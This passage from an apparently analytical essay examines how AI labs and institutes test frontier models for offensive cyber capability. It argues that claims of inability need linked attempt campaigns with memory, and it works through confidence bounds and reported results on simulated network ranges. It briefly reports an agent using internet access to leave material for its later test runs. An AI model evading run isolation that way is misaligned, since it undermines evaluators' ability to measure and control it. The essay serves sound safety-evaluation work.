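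McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per run. A curve can also flatten because of a time limit or a cap on steps. A curve that has stayed at zero automatically passes the test for flatness, even though the agent may just need more time to find its first useful clue.

### Whether fresh attempts can predict campaigns

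Campaigns take longer than independent attempts because each attempt has to wait for the one before. Evaluators could avoid the wait if gains from independent attempts predicted gains from feedback, but Yen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between the two across 26 combinations of model and benchmark. A model that benefited a lot from extra independent attempts was no more likely than others to benefit from feedback.

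Whether attempts were linked or independent affected which model looked best. On one set of programming problems, researchers chose among four models using ten practice problems, then tested the chosen model on new problems, allowing five attempts with feedback. Choosing by three linked attempts led to an average of 96.8 percent of the new problems being solved, compared with 70.8 percent when choosing by five independent attempts, and the linked practice runs cost less. So even a short series of linked attempts can predict success over a longer series better than independent attempts do. However, the feedback included details of failed tests, which makes the benefit larger than an agent would get from learning only that it had failed.

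In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) tried to forecast long runs from short ones. Four models worked on 57 olympiad-level mathematics problems, repeatedly criticising and revising their own proofs in a single session. The independence formula's forecast of the number of solved runs was off by about 7 out of 171 for Claude Opus 4.8, but by only 2.4 for GPT-5.5.

They then measured how much longer a model needs to complete a proof once it has the main idea. Using this measurement cut the forecast error to 2.9 for Claude but raised it to 3.7 for GPT-5.5. All of these errors are small, so fresh attempts predicted the long runs fairly well. But the models got no outside feedback on the problems, and the better forecast for Claude required giving it a sketch of a known solution, which someone testing for a dangerous ability may not have.

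Published campaigns are also still short. Yen and colleagues stopped at five attempts, and most of the other experiments on failure-informed retries described earlier stopped after two to sixteen. None of them shows how an agent uses notes from a hundred failures.

### No successes at equal cost

When every attempt fails, counting campaigns instead of individual attempts loses no precision, even though it turns 300 attempts into only 30 results. An evaluator who runs 30 campaigns of ten linked attempts at a task without a success has as precise a result as one who runs 300 independent attempts without a success.

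By the usual bound after zero successes, the first evaluator can put the per-attempt success rate below about 1 percent. Over ten attempts, that gives a limit of

1 − (0.05^(1/300))^10 = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The second evaluator has 30 failed campaigns, so the upper limit on the chance of success within ten attempts is also 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 percent. This limit doesn't depend on the agent being as likely to succeed on its tenth attempt as on its first, as the first evaluator's does, because the agent made all ten attempts with its notes in each campaign.

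The assumption of independence can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 percent chance of success on a fresh attempt, but its notes raise this to 10 percent from the sixth attempt on. It would fail 300 independent attempts in a row about 22 percent of the time, and the first evaluator would then report that ten attempts succeed less than 9.5 percent of the time, when the true figure for ten linked attempts is 42 percent. The chance that all 30 campaigns of ten linked attempts would fail is less than one in a million.

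The two tests cost the same only if linked attempts are no more expensive than fresh ones. At the prices in the study of Python bugs, 300 plain attempts cost as much as about 25 campaigns of ten attempts with a transcript. Running 25 campaigns instead of 30 would raise the upper limit from 9.5 to 11.3 percent, a small loss of precision in exchange for dropping the assumption. Longer records would cost more.

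The campaigns also don't measure what would happen on an eleventh attempt, so a claim about attackers who might try 50 times needs campaigns of 50 attempts. The 9.5 percent limit applies to a single task. If the 30 campaigns were spread evenly over ten tasks, with three failed campaigns on each, the limit for any one task would be 63 percent.

The result also covers only the memory design that the evaluator tested. Yen and colleagues found that replacing a model's full history with a summary lowered its success by 14 points on medical questions but barely changed it on programming problems. An attacker might keep a different kind of record or have the agent rewrite its own tools. If the evaluator divides the 30 campaigns equally among three designs and every campaign fails, the limit for each design is 26 percent. The 9.5 percent limit would then apply only to an attacker who picks one of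 the three at random, but an attacker who can test the designs on a copy of the target will pick the best one.

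## What a claim of inability can rest on

The reports published in 2026 on the most capable models mostly describe independent attempts, usually between 4 and 12 per task. These attempts show how often a model succeeds when it starts fresh, but a claim of inability needs more evidence than that.

### What current reports count

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, uses several ways of counting. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses others.

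| Test | Attempts per task | What the report counts |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, reverse engineering (OpenAI) | 4 | Success on one attempt, and on at least one of four |
| ExploitBench, browser-engine flaws (OpenAI) | 5 | All the progress made in any of the five |
| Capture-the-flag, recent models (AI Security Institute) | 5 | Average success rate |
| The Last Ones, a simulated company network (AI Security Institute) | 10 for the newest models | Complete intrusions, and average steps completed |

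OpenAI describes the SRE-Bench attempts as independent, and the other descriptions mention no notes passed between attempts. Memory within an attempt gets more attention. For example, in an earlier test with budgets of 50 million tokens, AISI used a tool that compresses the agent's history so that more of it fits in the model's context.

Evaluators have not increased the number of attempts since the reports that Wei and colleagues compared in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 got 12, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 30, and o1 got 10 in the British and American institutes' joint test. The attempts have become much longer. The AI Security Institute used to average ten runs of up to 2.5 million tokens on its easier challenges, and now averages five runs of up to 50 million on its harder ones. Longer runs suit newer models, but five failures at a challenge still can't rule out a 45 percent success rate.

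Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step intrusion, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete it in all 10 of its attempts, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent. But it completed 16 steps on average, and an agent that regularly gets halfway has a lot to pass on to its next attempt. The average number of steps is therefore more informative for a claim of inability than the lack of full completions.

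Averages can also hide successes. On ten long attack scenarios, Irregular measured an average success rate of 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of the ten at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved nine. A claim about what GPT-5.6 Sol can't do should start with the four scenarios it never solved.

OpenAI's system card already includes parts of a campaign-level test. ExploitBench pools progress across attempts, so a model gets credit for reaching one milestone on its second attempt and another on its fourth. But the agent never gets to use the pooled progress, so the score doesn't show whether it could combine the results of separate attempts. In a test of machine-learning skill, agents may submit up to three solutions and see the score after each, so they can try to improve on it.

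OpenAI also uses a cumulative measure when it tests whether attackers can talk a model into giving harmful help. The attackers adapt their strategy to the model's answers, and the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The same measure would work for testing dangerous abilities, with an agent attacking a network instead of an attacker questioning a model.

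### What the thresholds leave open

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when the company considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's summary, a model reaches Critical, the top level for cybersecurity, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

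Neither definition specifies a number of attempts, a budget or a success rate. Under a strict reading of either, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts "can" carry out the attack, though an evaluator who made only ten attempts would probably report that it can't.

In August 2026, before it had finished testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. This is the right framing because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is unable. In the system card published in September, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

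The card is more explicit about persistence when it describes attackers. OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk "at the operation and campaign level", and its list of threats includes repeated attempts and harmless-looking steps that a user combines across sessions. But the card's benchmarks mostly measure single attempts or groups of independent ones.

Wei and colleagues connect this gap to the law. US liability rules may require developers to consider foreseeable changes to their models. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models fine-tuned with up to a set amount of compute. If the law treats fine-tuning as foreseeable, it would presumably treat keeping notes the same way, since keeping notes takes less skill and developers sell tools for it.

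### Failures on Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its failures put its per-attempt success rate below 22 percent. At 22 percent, it would have a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five fresh attempts. So the failures show a large difference between the models, but they don't show that someone who kept trying with GPT-5.6 Sol would fail.

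According to Thesis9, the institute says the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and that results on the range are a lower bound on what models can do.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts did not form a campaign either. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November and that the median successful run took 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5.3 hours, so the 12 runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total, more than the 96 hours in four days. Some must have run at the same time, so they couldn't all have learned from one another. The models also had no internet access, which an agent in the institute's July tests had used to leave material for later runs.

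The setup error that gave the models extra access makes the newer models' successes less impressive, because an outside attacker would have to get that access first. But it makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, because the model failed even with that access. The missing security team and disabled safeguards have the same two effects. An evaluator who wants to support a claim of inability should therefore deliberately make the test easier for the agent.

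Conclusions drawn from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't apply to its successors. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Even a new version of the same model can overturn a negative result. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, when the institute first tested it. A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

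The AI Security Institute cautioned that the original failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A claim that the model couldn't attack such equipment would have gone beyond the evidence, whatever the number of attempts.

### Turning a failed test into a claim about campaigns

"GPT-5.6 Sol fails Zero Energy in testing" is a weak claim because almost any set of failures would support it. A stronger version might read as follows, though nobody has run the test it describes:

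> A person with no hacking skills who runs GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards has less than a 5 percent chance of compromising a fresh copy of Zero Energy in a campaign of up to five attempts. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. The agent keeps its transcripts and notes between attempts and learns whether each attempt succeeded. The 5 percent limit is a 95 percent confidence bound based on 59 campaigns, none of which succeeded.

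If every campaign fails, it takes at least 59 campaigns to conclude with the usual 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 5 percent. At a 5 percent success rate, the chance of no successes is 5.1 percent in 58 campaigns (0.95^58) and 4.8 percent in 59 (0.95^59).

Whether 5 percent is low enough depends on how many people might try. The last column below assumes that 20 actors each run one independent campaign and that the true success rate is at the limit.

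| Campaigns without a success | Upper limit per campaign | Chance that at least one of 20 actors succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 12 | 22% | 99% |
| 29 | 10% | 87% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

For a harm that would be catastrophic if it happened once, even 299 campaigns may be too few. The developer then needs a reason to think the task is far beyond the model, or an argument that doesn't depend on inability.

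Fifty-nine campaigns of five attempts each would require 295 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so at that price the whole test would cost about $50,000. Failed attempts may cost more, because they can run until the budget is gone. If all the campaigns ran in parallel on separate copies of the network, five attempts of 15.4 hours each would take a little over three days. Campaigns of 20 attempts would cost about $200,000 and take about 13 days. These sums are large for an academic group but small for a company that trains frontier models.

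If one campaign succeeds, the model can achieve the result, so "unable" is no longer accurate. The developer could still argue that success is rare. A test planned from the start to allow one success needs 93 campaigns to support the same 5 percent limit.

The claim holds only under its stated conditions. It doesn't cover someone with hacking skills, who could read the transcripts, spot the agent's mistake and tell it what to try next. Leaving out such help makes sense for measuring the model alone, but a developer whose risk model includes skilled attackers needs a second test in which an expert helps between attempts.

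Two reports on GPT-6 Astra show how much unstated conditions can matter. Irregular reported in September that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The same month, OpenAI reported that the model had built working attacks on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both of which OpenAI described as hardened. OpenAI's test gave the model up to 64 helper agents and web access. Irregular's test had no public internet access, and the two may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". Both reports can be accurate, but someone who read only Irregular's could have underestimated the model.

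The browser attack was also a small campaign. The model succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. OpenAI asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. An evaluator who had tested the official release only with fresh 12-hour attempts might have seen nothing but failures, though nobody tested how long an attack from scratch would have taken.

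### Whether a safety margin is enough

A developer could object that linked campaigns are unnecessary because memory often has a modest effect, as in the study of Python bugs. The developer could instead make independent attempts as usual and add a margin for learning.

That may work when the effect is modest, but the effect can be much larger. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that kept its earlier reasoning and compressed its history instead of losing it. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first of six levels, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with both settings on. This shows that a model can appear unable to do something mainly because it loses the record of what it has done. The settings preserved memory within a run, so the result doesn't show what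 notes from a failed attempt would add.

Adding a margin for memory is also expensive. To put the success rate of five-attempt campaigns below 5 percent using only fresh attempts, an evaluator needs about 290 failures without a success if memory makes no difference. The number rises to about 410 if memory could make each retry one and a half times as likely to succeed, and to about 760 if it could triple the chance. Testing campaigns directly takes 295 linked attempts, which would cost about as much as 350 fresh ones at the prices in the study of Python bugs. Even a modest margin therefore costs more than measuring the effect of memory, and the evaluator still has to guess how large the margin should be.

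Fresh attempts have the advantage that they can all run at once. On Zero Energy, the wait would be less than a day for a typical attempt, compared with three days for a campaign of five. A developer close to a release date might reasonably make fresh attempts first and run campaigns only if the model makes some progress. Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at The Last Ones show that partial progress is a better reason to start a campaign than success.

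### Targets that limit retries

Another objection is that a real company won't let an attacker fail five times. This is often true, and detection can cancel much of the benefit of learning from failure. But how far the objection applies depends on which part of an attack the claim of inability covers.

An attacker can look for flaws in a browser or a database on a private copy. In Irregular's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database that let it run commands on the server. An attacker could try hundreds of times to develop such an attack before targeting a victim's system. For claims about finding flaws, an evaluator should therefore assume as many retries as the attacker's budget allows.

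An attacker moving through a company's live network can't copy most of it, so a limit on attempts is reasonable there. But that limit has to come from evidence about defenders, which the AI Security Institute's ranges haven't yet provided. The institute says it plans to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. A campaign in such a test would end when the defenders shut the agent out, so 59 campaigns without a success would support the 5 percent limit on the success rate, with the chance of detection already taken into account.

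Such a claim would apply only to targets with defenders at least as good as those in the test. Part of the safety would come from the victim's security team rather than from limits on what the model can do, so a small company without such a team would get less protection than the claim suggests.

A failed attempt can make a target easier to attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using progress a different model had made earlier on the same system. RAND warns that the same could happen in real attacks when a company only partly repairs the damage after an incident. Attackers who share no information could then still build on each other's attempts.

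OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems across many steps. It finds this reassuring because it gives the company chances to refuse, block or ban them. The argument is plausible for a model that people can use only through OpenAI's own services, but it wouldn't apply to a model that people can download. It also can't support a claim that the model is unable to help, because it relies on safeguards.

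### Memory designs that nobody tested

Evaluators can't test every kind of memory an attacker might use, just as they can't test every possible prompt or tool. With prompts and tools, they choose strong versions and report which ones they used, rather than testing models without any.

A sensible minimum for memory is whatever the developer already recommends or sells. The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were options in OpenAI's API, so an attacker could have turned them on without inventing anything. The evaluator could also add one condition with full transcripts, one with notes the agent writes for itself, and one where the agent rewrites its own scaffold after each failure.

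Running 59 campaigns with each of these three designs would take 885 attempts, or about $150,000 at the Zero Energy price. If none succeeded, the 5 percent limit would hold even for an attacker who knows which of the three works best. The claim could be wrong only if the best design had a success rate of 5 percent or more and still failed 59 times in a row, and the chance of that is less than 5 percent.

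Testing can't rule out that an attacker will come up with a fourth design that works better, but a developer can name the events that would end the claim, such as a new version of the model, a new memory feature or a published method that beats the tested designs on similar tasks. After any of these, the developer would have to run the campaigns again or stop making the claim.
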